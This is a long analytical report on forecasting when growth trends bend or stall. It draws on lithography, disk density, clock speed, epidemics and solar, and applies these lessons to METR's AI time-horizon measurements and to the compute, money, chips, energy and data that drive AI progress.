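Several of these doubters had identified a real constraint. Silicon dioxide did reach its minimum thickness, and pre-training did start to bring smaller gains. Falling childhood mortality supplied most of the increase in life expectancy before 1950, and it cannot fall below zero. But a new insulator, training in reasoning, and better survival after 65 kept the wider trends going.

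Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, calls a version of this pattern the bypass principle. People can see an obstacle before they can see most of the ways around it, so they overestimate how much it will delay progress. Forecasters can also name only some of the causes of a trend. If customers will pay for better chips or better models, a company that exhausts one method has a strong incentive to look for another, and its competitors are looking too.

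This is a good reason to doubt an argument that infers the end of a trend from one bottleneck. But the pattern is easier to find afterwards, because people can then choose which trend mattered. Clock speed stalled while total computation kept growing. That fits the pattern if computation was what mattered, but for a programmer in 2005 whose software could use only one core, the trend that mattered had stalled.

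The pattern also doesn't show how long a replacement will take to arrive. Seagate correctly identified the successor to its old recording method, but it arrived about ten years late. A delay that long would make most current forecasts of automated AI research wrong, even if progress eventually resumed. In November 2024 the successor to pre-training was already on sale, so anyone could have checked whether it worked, whereas aircraft makers in 1976 had no comparable successor that anyone would buy.

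### How much should false alarms count?

Hoekstra's chart is famous because the forecasters on it look foolish. Correct forecasts of a slowdown attract less attention, so a collection of well-known false alarms is little help in estimating how often such forecasts are wrong. In 1975 Gordon Moore correctly predicted that the doubling time for components on a chip would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade, because designers had used up much of the scope for clever layouts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth instead fell from about 2% a year in the 1960s to under 1%, and demographers who expected a slowdown were right.

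Even a complete record of forecasts would be hard to interpret, because the number of false alarms mostly reflects how long the trend lasted. If a trend lasts 30 years and a critic predicts every year that it will end within 12 months, the critic will be wrong 29 times and then right. Someone who predicts continuation every year will be right 29 times but wrong in the only year the forecast mattered, when the trend ended.

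A long run of false alarms does make the next alarm weaker evidence. Suppose a trend has a 5% chance of ending in a given year, and critics announce its end in 60% of the years when it continues and 90% of the years when it stops. After an announcement, the chance that it will end that year is

(0.05 × 0.9)/(0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7%

The critics have raised the estimate only from 5% to 7%. Ignoring them returns it to 5%, and their past mistakes are no reason to go lower.

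In October 2025 the IEA again forecast a slowdown in solar power, with installations dipping slightly between 2026 and 2028, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The IEA's record made this forecast easy to dismiss, but it now expects a larger fall, from a revised 634 GW in 2025 to 547 GW in 2026, as Øvrebø reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026). That would be the first fall in more than a decade. The main cause is a Chinese reform that makes solar producers sell their power on the open market at much lower prices. The research firm BloombergNEF was still forecasting 649 GW in August and has since cut its figure to 556 GW.

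The fall may be brief. SolarPower Europe, which also forecast a decline in 2026, argued that it would not be a structural slowdown, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The IEA expects growth to resume in 2027, but it forecasts annual installations of 632 GW in 2030, about the same as in 2025.

Forecasters also learn from their errors, so the direction of their past mistakes is a poor guide to the direction of the next one. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected them in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Someone who now raises those forecasts further because experts have always been too cautious about AI may be correcting for the same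 error twice.

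## Can the data show a bend before it arrives?

On a logistic curve, most of the slowing comes late, and ordinary measurement error can easily hide the small amount that comes early. Forecasters therefore can't rely on growth data alone and also need to consider the arguments about bottlenecks.

### A worked example

The percentage growth rate on a logistic curve is r(1 − y/K), where r is the initial rate, y is the current level and K is the ceiling. At 10% of the ceiling, the rate is therefore only 10% lower than it was at the start. Suppose a measure of AI progress starts out doubling every four months, slightly faster than METR's time horizon has doubled since 2023. At 10% of its ceiling, it would be doubling every 4.4 months.

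The time left before the halfway point can be calculated from y/(K − y), the ratio of the growth so far to the growth still to come. On a logistic curve, this ratio keeps growing exponentially at the original rate r, even as y levels off. It rises from 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling to 1 at 50%. That ninefold increase takes log₂9, or about 3.2, doublings, which is about 13 months.

| Share of ceiling | Current doubling time (months) | Shortfall from the original exponential | Months until half the ceiling |
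|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | 1% | 27 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 5% | 17 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 10% | 13 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 20% | 8 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 30% | 5 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 50% | 0 |

At the halfway point, the measure has less than one doubling left. A forecast that extended the four-month doubling time from the 10% mark would be too high by a factor of 1.8 after 13 months and a factor of nine after 25 months.

A forecaster would need accurate measurements to notice the bend in time. METR (2026) puts the error bars on its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. A model whose time horizon is half what the trend predicts is therefore within the usual error, and a logistic curve does not fall to half of its early exponential trend until it reaches half its ceiling.

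Even with several models, the estimated doubling time is imprecise. Suppose METR measured seven leading models at two-month intervals, each with an independent error of that size. If the true doubling time were four months, the estimate would fall between about 2.9 and 6.4 months 95% of the time. While the curve climbs from 10% to 50% of its ceiling, the doubling time averages about 5.5 months, which is within that range. A full year of data, ending when the growth rate had already halved, would therefore still be consistent with no slowdown. This slightly exaggerates the problem, because METR's errors are correlated, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual scores.

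### Errors in fitted ceilings

Fitting a logistic curve to early data means estimating the ceiling from data that barely depend on it. Two logistic curves can have the same early growth but ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000. When the first reaches 100, the second has reached 110, and an exponential with the same early growth has reached 111. Errors of 10% in the data can make the two logistic curves hard to tell apart, and errors of 1% can do the same for the second curve and the exponential.

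Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data, varying the precision of the data and the share of the curve that the data covered. According to Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, if the data cover about half the curve and each point has an error of about 10%, the estimated ceiling is accurate to within 20% at 95% confidence.

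That is fairly good accuracy, but it comes too late to be a warning, because the growth rate has already halved by the time the data cover half the curve. METR's errors are also many times larger than 10%. And Debecker and Modis knew that their simulated data followed a logistic curve, whereas someone looking at a real trend has to guess.

The errors also tend to be on the low side. After many thousands of fits, Modis warned that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisy data make this worse. Modis usually made several fits with different weights on the data and kept the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. A logistic curve fitted to a noisy exponential is therefore likely to show a ceiling not far above the latest data point, whether or not one exists.

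### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemiologists have daily data and understand why an epidemic eventually slows, so they should find turning points easier to forecast than AI researchers do. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, tried it with the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. Their model assumes that susceptible people enter lockdown at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. Early on, infections grow at the rate

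(R₀ − 1)g

where R₀ is the number of people each infected person would go on to infect without a lockdown, and g is the rate at which infected people recover or die. Under lockdown, the growth rate gradually changes to

(R₀ · p/(p + q) − 1)g

If the lockdown is strict enough, this second rate is negative and infections peak. Otherwise infections keep growing exponentially, but more slowly, until too few people are left to infect. The curve bends in both cases, so a bend does not show that a peak is coming. With one set of values from the Spanish data, the doubling time lengthens from 1.7 days to about a month and stays there. In this report's terms, that is a slowdown, though for some weeks it would look like the start of a stall.

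Using data from Spain up to 29 March 2020, Castro and colleagues found that both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth were plausible, and they estimated a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Infections peaked around 18 April. That doesn't show that 26% was a bad estimate, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, and the stricter lockdown may well have changed the outcome.

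Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues also fitted the model to an artificial epidemic with no measurement errors, and a wide range of futures still matched the growth phase. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. They point out that a standard logistic curve cannot represent an epidemic that slows without stopping. A forecaster who fits one has assumed there is a ceiling before looking at the data, and can use the fit only to estimate where that ceiling would be.

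Studies of other outbreaks found that estimates became reliable only around or after the turning point. The method in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* could detect each of three turning points in Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak 5 to 10 days after it occurred. Using data up to one day after the last turning point, the method estimated a total of 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. With 12 more days of data, the estimate rose to 249, just outside that range.

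*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found something similar for Zika in Brazil, where estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilized once the data ran slightly past the turning point. It also used evidence from outside the case counts. Local mosquito numbers drop sharply from May each year, so the turning point would probably come before May 2016. Knowing what drives a trend can therefore narrow down when it will bend, even if the curve doesn't yet show it.

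### An S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons

The Wharton team whose S-curve failed in early 2026 had much less data than the epidemiologists. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. They first fitted a single logistic curve, which had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The curve's inflection point, where the horizon gains the most minutes per month, fell on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of roughly four hours.

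Their main proposal was a product of two S-curves:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here h is the time horizon and d is the model's release date. The logistic curve b represents the base model, and r represents training in reasoning, which counts as zero for models without it. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. On this account, base models improved quickly and then levelled off, while reasoning training kept the time horizon growing. Multiplying several S-curves that rise one after another can produce near-exponential growth for years, but the product levels off when the last curve does.

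The product model had an error of 204. It put the inflection point at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Its projections stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened. Ge and colleagues accepted that another breakthrough could keep growth going, but said that judging its likelihood would require knowledge of the field.

The paper is dated 9 February 2026. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the 12-hour horizon. Even the low end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the single curve's implied ceiling. The product model's forecast was also much too low, because it followed METR's trend closely, and extending METR's original doubling time from o3 gives about five hours for that month. METR had published a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, but that model was not among the 15. In May, METR added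 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

### Why the better fit gave a worse forecast

The errors of 27 and 340 are in squared minutes, so they correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. Scoring a curve this way puts almost all the weight on the models with the longest horizons. A 10% miss on a horizon of 150 minutes adds 225 to the total before averaging. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes instead of two seconds is wrong by a factor of 60 but adds less than 4 to the total. METR instead fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally for every model.

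The single S-curve therefore mostly described the models released since late 2024. Their horizons, measured in minutes, had risen in a nearly straight line, like the middle of a logistic curve, so the fit put the inflection point there. But a few noisy points from an exponential can look just as straight over two or three doublings. The S-curve also had three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the same data they had used to fit it. Its low error showed that it could pass close to the recent points, but was weak evidence of where the next one would be.

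Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They called the comparison of errors unfair and continued exponential growth plausible, and said they wanted to show how fragile existing forecasts were. They were right that 15 data points could not rule out a plateau. But they also wrote in their abstract that the data do not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons". That claim was too strong when they wrote it and looked worse within two weeks.

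METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, and when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). The second reason is stronger. As the worked example shows, growth at 10% of the ceiling would look almost normal. The lack of a visible slowdown is therefore only weak evidence that the ceiling is far away, though it does count against a ceiling that the trend has almost reached.

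### The vertical scale matters

The inflection date of June 2025 also depends on measuring progress in minutes. The same test results could give a different date, or none, on another scale. A logistic curve has no inflection point on a logarithmic scale, because its slope falls from the start. If the value of an AI system rose with the square of its time horizon, the inflection point in value would come when the horizon reached two-thirds of its ceiling instead of half, which is one original doubling time later.

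The choice of scale would matter less if AI capability had a natural unit. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as one from 20 to 30, so we can say whether warming has sped up or slowed down. Nobody has such a scale for AI capability. Tests can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, and any claim that progress is accelerating or slowing compares the sizes of successive improvements.

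Time horizons illustrate the difficulty. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added more hours than all earlier AI progress combined, yet it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about a dozen since GPT-2. Hours seem to exaggerate the improvement, but doublings are not obviously the right measure either. A mathematician may solve in a minute a problem that would take a beginner weeks of study, and few people would conclude that the mathematician is thousands of times as able.

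Other measures have the same weakness. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into a single score, which has risen in closer to a straight line while time horizons have grown exponentially. The size of each step on the index depends on the formula its designers chose to link ability to test scores. Changes in the tests can also bend a trend. METR's collection combines very short tasks with longer ones. If success on the longer tasks rises more steeply with ability, steady improvement would produce an upward kink where the two sets meet.

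Drew Nguyen and Fithian examined the scale directly, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, α is the AI's ability, t is the human time, and f is a flexible curve that never falls. They fitted the model to some groups of tasks and tested it on others. It predicted success better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures, although the differences for most individual AI systems were too small to be sure of.

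The function f was close to a straight line, except for a nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, which makes some tenfold increases easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each AI's estimated ability, α, on a suitably stretched scale, the chart was almost identical to METR's. METR's trend may therefore be a good record of general ability on these tasks, even where its estimates in hours and minutes are inaccurate.

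Longer tasks are a bigger concern. METR's longest tasks take a person about 30 hours, and Fithian and Nguyen see no reason to assume that the relation between time and difficulty will stay straight beyond that. Steady improvement in AI would look like a slowdown in time horizons if week-long tasks turn out to be unusually hard for their length, and like an acceleration if they turn out to be unusually easy.

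A complete stall is easier to recognise than a slowdown. If AI systems stop improving on tasks that still leave room for improvement, the line is flat in hours, doublings or any other unit that rises with ability. But the line flattens only once the stall has begun, so forecasters get no advance warning.

### Acceleration is hard to detect too

A forecaster who expects AI research to speed itself up has a similar problem because hyperbolic growth also starts out looking exponential. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much data it would take to tell the two apart. In their model, progress consists of separate ideas that arrive at random times, and each one multiplies AI capability by the same factor. If growth is exponential, ideas arrive at a constant average rate. If it is hyperbolic, each idea also multiplies the arrival rate by e^ℓ, where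 ℓ > 0.

An observer watches the first n ideas arrive and then decides which kind of growth it is. To keep the chance of error at or below α in either case, the smallest sufficient number of ideas is approximately

n* ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

when ℓ is small. Here z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For a 5% chance of error, z is 1.645 and the formula becomes 3.2/ℓ^(2/3). In words, the weaker the acceleration per idea, the more ideas the observer has to see, and halving ℓ raises the number by about 60%. The power of two-thirds appears because the gap between the two arrival rates widens with every idea. The total evidence grows roughly as ℓ²n³, and a reliable decision needs a fixed amount of it.

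Li and colleagues calculated exact values for growth that starts with a doubling time of about 4.5 months. The time left in the table is the time until the equation reaches infinity.

| Effect of each idea on capability | Ideas needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% increase | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% increase | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
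| Tenfold increase | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress comes in many small steps, the observer can detect acceleration with more than half of the time still left. If it comes in doublings, capability has grown 512-fold by the time of the decision, and on average less than two months remain. Li and colleagues stress that these are illustrations, not forecasts, and nobody knows how large an advance a typical idea in AI research brings.

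Unlike any real forecaster, the observer in this model also sees every idea as it arrives and knows the original rate and the exact value of ℓ. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that not knowing the original rate would raise the number of ideas needed by about 60%. People outside AI companies mostly see finished models, each combining many ideas, and this grouping can only make detection harder.

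Mistakes in the analysis can also look like acceleration. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting error that tended to lower the time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Because the strong models are the recent ones, the error made the trend too steep. METR corrected it in March 2026.

METR's actual data don't show whether growth in the time horizon will speed up, slow down or stay exponential. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four shapes to the data, including a straight line on the logarithmic scale, one that curves upwards and one that levels off, and all four fitted equally well. The straight line gives a 95% probability that the time horizon will reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033. For the upward curve, the range is July 2028 to March 2032.

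## Which warning signs came before the stalls?

It is hard to tell from a growth curve alone when the growth will end, so forecasters also look for other warning signs. Looking only at trends that ended can show how often a sign comes before a stall, but not how often it is a false alarm, so the table also includes two trends that continued, the cost of solar panels and transistor density. Transistor density doubled about every two years for four decades before slowing somewhat.

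For trends that ended, a number shows roughly how many years before the end the sign became visible. A zero means the sign became visible only as growth was ending or later, and a dash means it did not appear.

| Sign | Clock speed (stalled 2004) | Aircraft speed (stalled 1965) | Disk density (slowed 2010) | US energy use (slowed 1973) | Transistor density (continued) | Solar cost (continued) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
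| Inputs rise faster than the gains they buy | 5 | 0 | Unclear | – | Yes | Yes |
| Known limit, no proven way round it | 5 | – | 10 | – | Yes | No |
| Successor technology keeps slipping | – | 0 | 0 | – | Yes | Yes |
| Buyers stop paying for more | – | 4 | – | 0 | In part | No |
| Related measures drift apart | 6 | 0 | 10+ | – | Yes | Yes |
| Official targets stay fixed while results fall behind | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | No | No |

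Six cases chosen in hindsight support only rough judgements. Several entries are debatable, and anyone who knows how a trend ended will find its warning signs more easily.

### Why a common sign tells a forecaster little

Suppose a trend has a 20% chance of stalling within five years. A certain sign appears before 90% of stalls, but also in 80% of trends that continue. If the sign appears, the chance of a stall becomes

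(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%

The sign preceded nearly every stall, yet seeing it barely changes the forecast. Now take a sign that appears before only 60% of stalls, but in just 10% of continuing trends:

(0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

This rarer sign misses four stalls in ten but is still far more useful, because the ratio between its two rates is 6, compared with about 1.1 for the common sign. The common sign is more informative when it is missing than when it is present, because its absence lowers the chance of a stall from 20% to 11%.

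### Rising research effort

A common warning sign is that each improvement takes more effort than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. It found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Moore's law continued at about the same pace because the industry kept adding researchers, but each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by the same factor.

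The 18-fold rise in effort took about four decades, or some 20 doublings, so each doubling needed roughly 15% more effort than the one before. If the industry had stopped adding researchers, progress would have slowed fairly gradually, with each doubling taking about 15% longer than the one before. The next five doublings would have taken around 15 years rather than ten.

Bloom and colleagues found rising research effort and falling research productivity in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. Nintil, a blog, mentions a later study that found the same outside the United States. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that this is unsurprising. After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and there was never much reason to expect the next doubling to be as easy as the first. That objection gives forecasters another reason to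 treat rising effort as normal.

Solar power showed the same warning sign throughout its growth. Under Wright's law, each further fall in panel costs required another doubling of cumulative production, but production grew fast enough to keep costs falling. Whether inputs can keep growing is therefore more useful to a forecaster than their past growth.

### Limits set by physics and limits set by habit

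Forecasters have predicted the end of optical lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon, since 1977. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed how they arrived at the limit. The smallest feature that a machine can print is

k × wavelength / numerical aperture

where numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends mostly on the optics and on the light-sensitive coating on the silicon. In the late 1970s, experts took k to be 1 and thought it would be difficult to use wavelengths below 0.24 micrometres. They put the largest practical aperture at about 0.167, which gave a limit of 1.44 micrometres.

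The aperture figure came partly from what factories were used to. A lens with a larger aperture prints finer detail but stays in focus over a shorter distance, equal to 0.5 × wavelength / aperture². Chipmakers wanted that distance to be at least three times the size of the smallest feature. With k at 1, this limits the aperture to 0.5/3, or about 0.167.

Over the next decade, lens makers produced apertures of more than 0.4, chipmakers learned to work with a shallower focus, and better coatings lowered k to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994 experts had lowered their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected to need a replacement within three or four years. They were wrong again, as chipmakers eventually used a wavelength of 0.193 micrometres, an aperture of 1.35 and a k of about 0.28, which gives a limit of 0.04 micrometres, a thirty-sixth of the original.

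Disk drives had a similar run of false alarms, followed by a correct one. *The future of magnetic data storage technology* (Thompson and Best, IBM, 2000) listed earlier predictions that density would never exceed 2, 7 or 130 megabits per square inch. The best drives of 2000 had nearly a hundred times the density of the highest predicted limit. Thompson and Best still warned of a new limit, because heat can reverse the magnetization of a small grain, whereas the earlier limits had reflected engineering difficulties.

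Thompson and Best calculated that simply shrinking everything would fail at about 40 gigabits per square inch, that various adjustments could raise this limit to between 100 and 200, and that perpendicular recording might add another factor of two to four, for a maximum of 800. Density growth did slow sharply about ten years later, as drives approached 1,000 gigabits per square inch. Thompson and Best also correctly expected progress to slow rather than stop. Few others were as cautious. In 2006, Hitachi's scientists expected disk capacity to keep doubling for at least another 10 to 20 years, according to Computerwoche's *50 years of hard disk drive innovation*.

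Only one of the four warnings was correct, which is a poor record for this sign, but that warning had the best argument behind it. The semiconductor roadmap's red entries, which marked requirements with no known solution, were less informative because they were routine. Solid State Technology noted that the red entries of 1999 had also appeared in earlier editions. A physical limit does not always stop progress either. Engineers got past the minimum thickness of silicon dioxide by replacing the material.

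Companies can disagree about the limit of the same component. Clayton Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992) documents this in disk drives. Some manufacturers decided that recording heads made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, were close to their limit and moved to thin-film heads. Others, including Fujitsu and Hitachi, kept working on ferrite and improved it much further. Progress levelled off at a different point for each company, and those that switched early gained no strategic advantage.

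Expecting a technology to reach a limit can also cause its progress to stall. Henderson cites Christensen's finding that when companies expected a component to stop improving, they invested in its replacement, and the old component then stopped improving. A flattening curve at one company may therefore reflect only its managers' expectations, not a limit of the technology.

Disagreement about where a limit lies matters less when the trend is fast. In 2001 the ITRS put the shortest practical clock cycle at 14 to 16 inverter delays. A year later, in *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4*, Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues put the optimal logic depth per stage at about half that. A factor of two is a large technical disagreement, but for a quantity that doubles every two years, it moves the date of the limit by only two years.

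### When a late successor matters

Heat twice threatened to slow the growth of disk density, and the outcome depended on whether a new recording method was ready. ScienceBlog reports that Hitachi's researchers expected the existing method to become unreliable much beyond 120 gigabits per square inch. But they already had perpendicular recording working. Drive makers switched to it, and density kept growing at its old pace. When perpendicular recording neared its own limit, heat-assisted recording was not ready, and growth slowed.

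A successor technology can arrive decades late without stalling progress, as happened in lithography. Trade magazines had been announcing X-ray lithography as the successor to optical lithography since 1982, and IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on it by 1994. In 2001 Robert Doering of Texas Instruments said that a commercial system using extreme ultraviolet light might be ready by 2008 or earlier, according to the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. Chipmakers began mass production with it in about 2019. Transistor density kept rising in the meantime because optical lithography kept improving. Similarly, solar manufacturers waited decades for thin-film panels to displace crystalline silicon, while silicon became cheaper.

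It is useful to compare when the old method will reach its limit with when its replacement will be on sale. Companies tend to be optimistic about the second date. The 1999 roadmap had a more realistic rule for one kind of change: replacing the materials at the heart of a transistor normally takes ten years or more (Burggraaf, 2000, *1999 ITRS*). The new insulators fit this rule, taking about 12 years.

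The same ten-year rule would have helped with disks. Seagate demonstrated heat-assisted recording in the laboratory in 2012, so the rule predicts a product in 2022, which was two years too early. The company's own projection of 2014 was ten years too early. One success outside the field where the rule originated doesn't establish it, but the laboratory demonstration clearly did not mean that a product was close.

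A successor technology can also revive a trend that seems to be maturing. Disk density grew by about 50% a year until 1971 and by around 25% a year for the next two decades, according to StorageNewsletter. New read heads and other improvements then raised growth to 60% a year. A forecaster in 1985 who thought the slowdown meant density was nearing a limit would have missed the fastest growth in the industry's history.

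### Measures that drift apart

Processor performance depends on clock speed and on how much work the chip does in each cycle. According to *The End of an Era in Processor Evolution*, work per cycle had been growing tenfold a decade, so performance could grow a hundredfold with only a tenfold increase in clock speed. When work per cycle levelled off, designers kept performance growing by raising clock speeds by up to a hundredfold a decade.

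The change was visible by 1998. That December, the editorial *It's Time for a Different Approach* complained that companies had used many millions of transistors to run more instructions at once and had "precious little" to show for it. Performance was still growing by 55% a year, but little of that came from the extra complexity. In June 2000, Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues warned in *Clock Rate versus IPC* that clock speed gains were diminishing too, and that signals in the wires were not speeding up as transistors shrank. They expected performance to grow by only 12.5% a year, according to *Clock Rate Vs. IPC*, a set of University of Utah course questions about the paper. At that rate, performance doubles in about six years, compared with 19 months at 55%.

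The warning was easy to ignore for anyone following only clock speeds, because their growth sped up shortly before it stalled. *The revolution inside the box* says that in 2000 the path to faster clocks and deeper pipelines seemed clear to many researchers. Intel doubled the speed of its fastest processor in the two years to November 2002, then added only 25% in the next two and a half, according to AnandTech's *The brakes on CPU power*.

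Measures of the same technology also commonly drift apart in trends that continue. Transistor density kept rising after clock speed stalled, and the cost of solar panels fell far faster than their efficiency rose. Disk access times improved more slowly than density for decades, including years when density was growing fastest. The processor case was more worrying because growth had come from two sources and now came from only one, which relied partly on pipelining, and pipelining was nearly used up.

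### Buyers and targets

Trends that depend on a few large customers can lose them quickly. In 1961 President Kennedy cancelled production of the B-70, a bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound. That was four years before growth in the airspeed record effectively ended, and well before airlines turned down Concorde. American energy users gave no similar warning, because they had little reason to cut back until the embargo raised prices.

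Progress may continue even after a technology loses some buyers. Doering pointed out in 2001 that chips made in small numbers were benefiting less from each new generation, because the cost of the masks used to print them was rising quickly. He thought it entirely likely that cost would end progress before physical limits did. But makers of high-volume chips kept buying, and chip density kept growing.

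Official targets gave no advance warning in any of the cases. Design & Reuse reported that the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) gave a clock frequency of 2.1 GHz for 2001, and that manufacturers were reaching it that year. Results fell behind the targets only after clock speeds had stalled. In 2005, a forecaster could still have used that gap to abandon the old trend two years before the ITRS did. Energy forecasters had a similar opportunity in 1975.

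### The signs worth watching

The best warning sign was that the old method was close to a physical limit while any replacement was many years from being a product. This combination appeared before two of the four stalls, about five years ahead for clock speed and ten for disk density, and was not clearly present in either of the two trends that continued. Six cases is a tiny sample, though. A common correction for small samples adds one to the number of cases with the sign and two to the total, which gives rates of 3/6 for stalls and 1/4 for continuing trends. With those rates, seeing the combination would raise a 20% chance of a stall to 33%, which is worth acting on but far from a prediction.

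Dependence on a single source of growth is also worth watching if engineers can estimate how much more growth that source can provide. For clock speed, the only clear example here, this sign appeared four to six years before the stall. The loss of the main buyer gave at most four years' notice. Rising effort, a delayed successor and shifting metrics are too common to be strong evidence of a coming stall by themselves.

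A forecaster who finds none of these signs still can't rule out a slowdown. American energy use showed none of them before the 1973 oil embargo.

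## Are the inputs to AI progress close to a limit?

AI time horizons were still growing exponentially in November 2026, and faster than their long-run average. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest measurements, which use an enlarged set of tasks, including some that would take a person far longer than any in the old set. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth per year.

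In March 2025, METR first estimated the doubling time at about seven months. In early 2026 it put the figure at 131 days (just over four months) for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The November figure is about 110 days. The rise from 89 is weak evidence of a slowdown because METR changed the tasks in between. Its previous change of tasks moved the doubling time since 2024 by about as much, from 109 days to 89.

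METR needed the longer tasks because the old set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, as METR warned in May 2026. Calibrating long tasks takes many hours of skilled work. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours. METR's early 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of those lengths came from timing people, and the rest were estimates. ErnestScribbler also points out that if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. Outsiders can't test for this bias without more of METR's data.

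The horizon depends on inputs that companies have to keep increasing. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the growth of training runs could continue to 2030, and considered power and chips the tightest constraints. Its later study, *AI in 2030*, judges that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing on trend until then. It considers the trend most likely to be broken by a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, or the automation of research, which could speed progress up. But somebody still has to pay for this growth, and newer figures show more clearly where each input could fall short.

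| Input | Latest growth per year | Nearest limit | When it may bind | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5× | Runs longer than nine months stop being worthwhile | About 2027 | Pipelining in processors |
| Money | 3× to 4× at OpenAI and Anthropic | Revenue and willingness to lend | Before 2030 | The 1973 oil shock |
| Chips | 2.5× in capacity sold | Factory output | Already | Disk density after 2010 |
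| Electricity | About 3× at the largest site | Grid access and construction time | By 2030 | Noise limits on supersonic flight |
| Text | About 2.2× needed | Roughly 300 trillion tokens | About 2028 | The insulating layer in transistors |
| Checkable tasks | No public figure | Cost of making and running long tasks | Unknown | Clock speed after 1998 |

Several of these dates are rough calculations from the growth rates, and only those for training runs and text have published ranges.

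### Training runs and the money behind them

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The cost of a training run has grown 3.5 times a year, and performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so these two trends account for all of the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending contributed nearly four-fifths of it. If budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow only about 1.5 times a year. That growth would also be uneven, because performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

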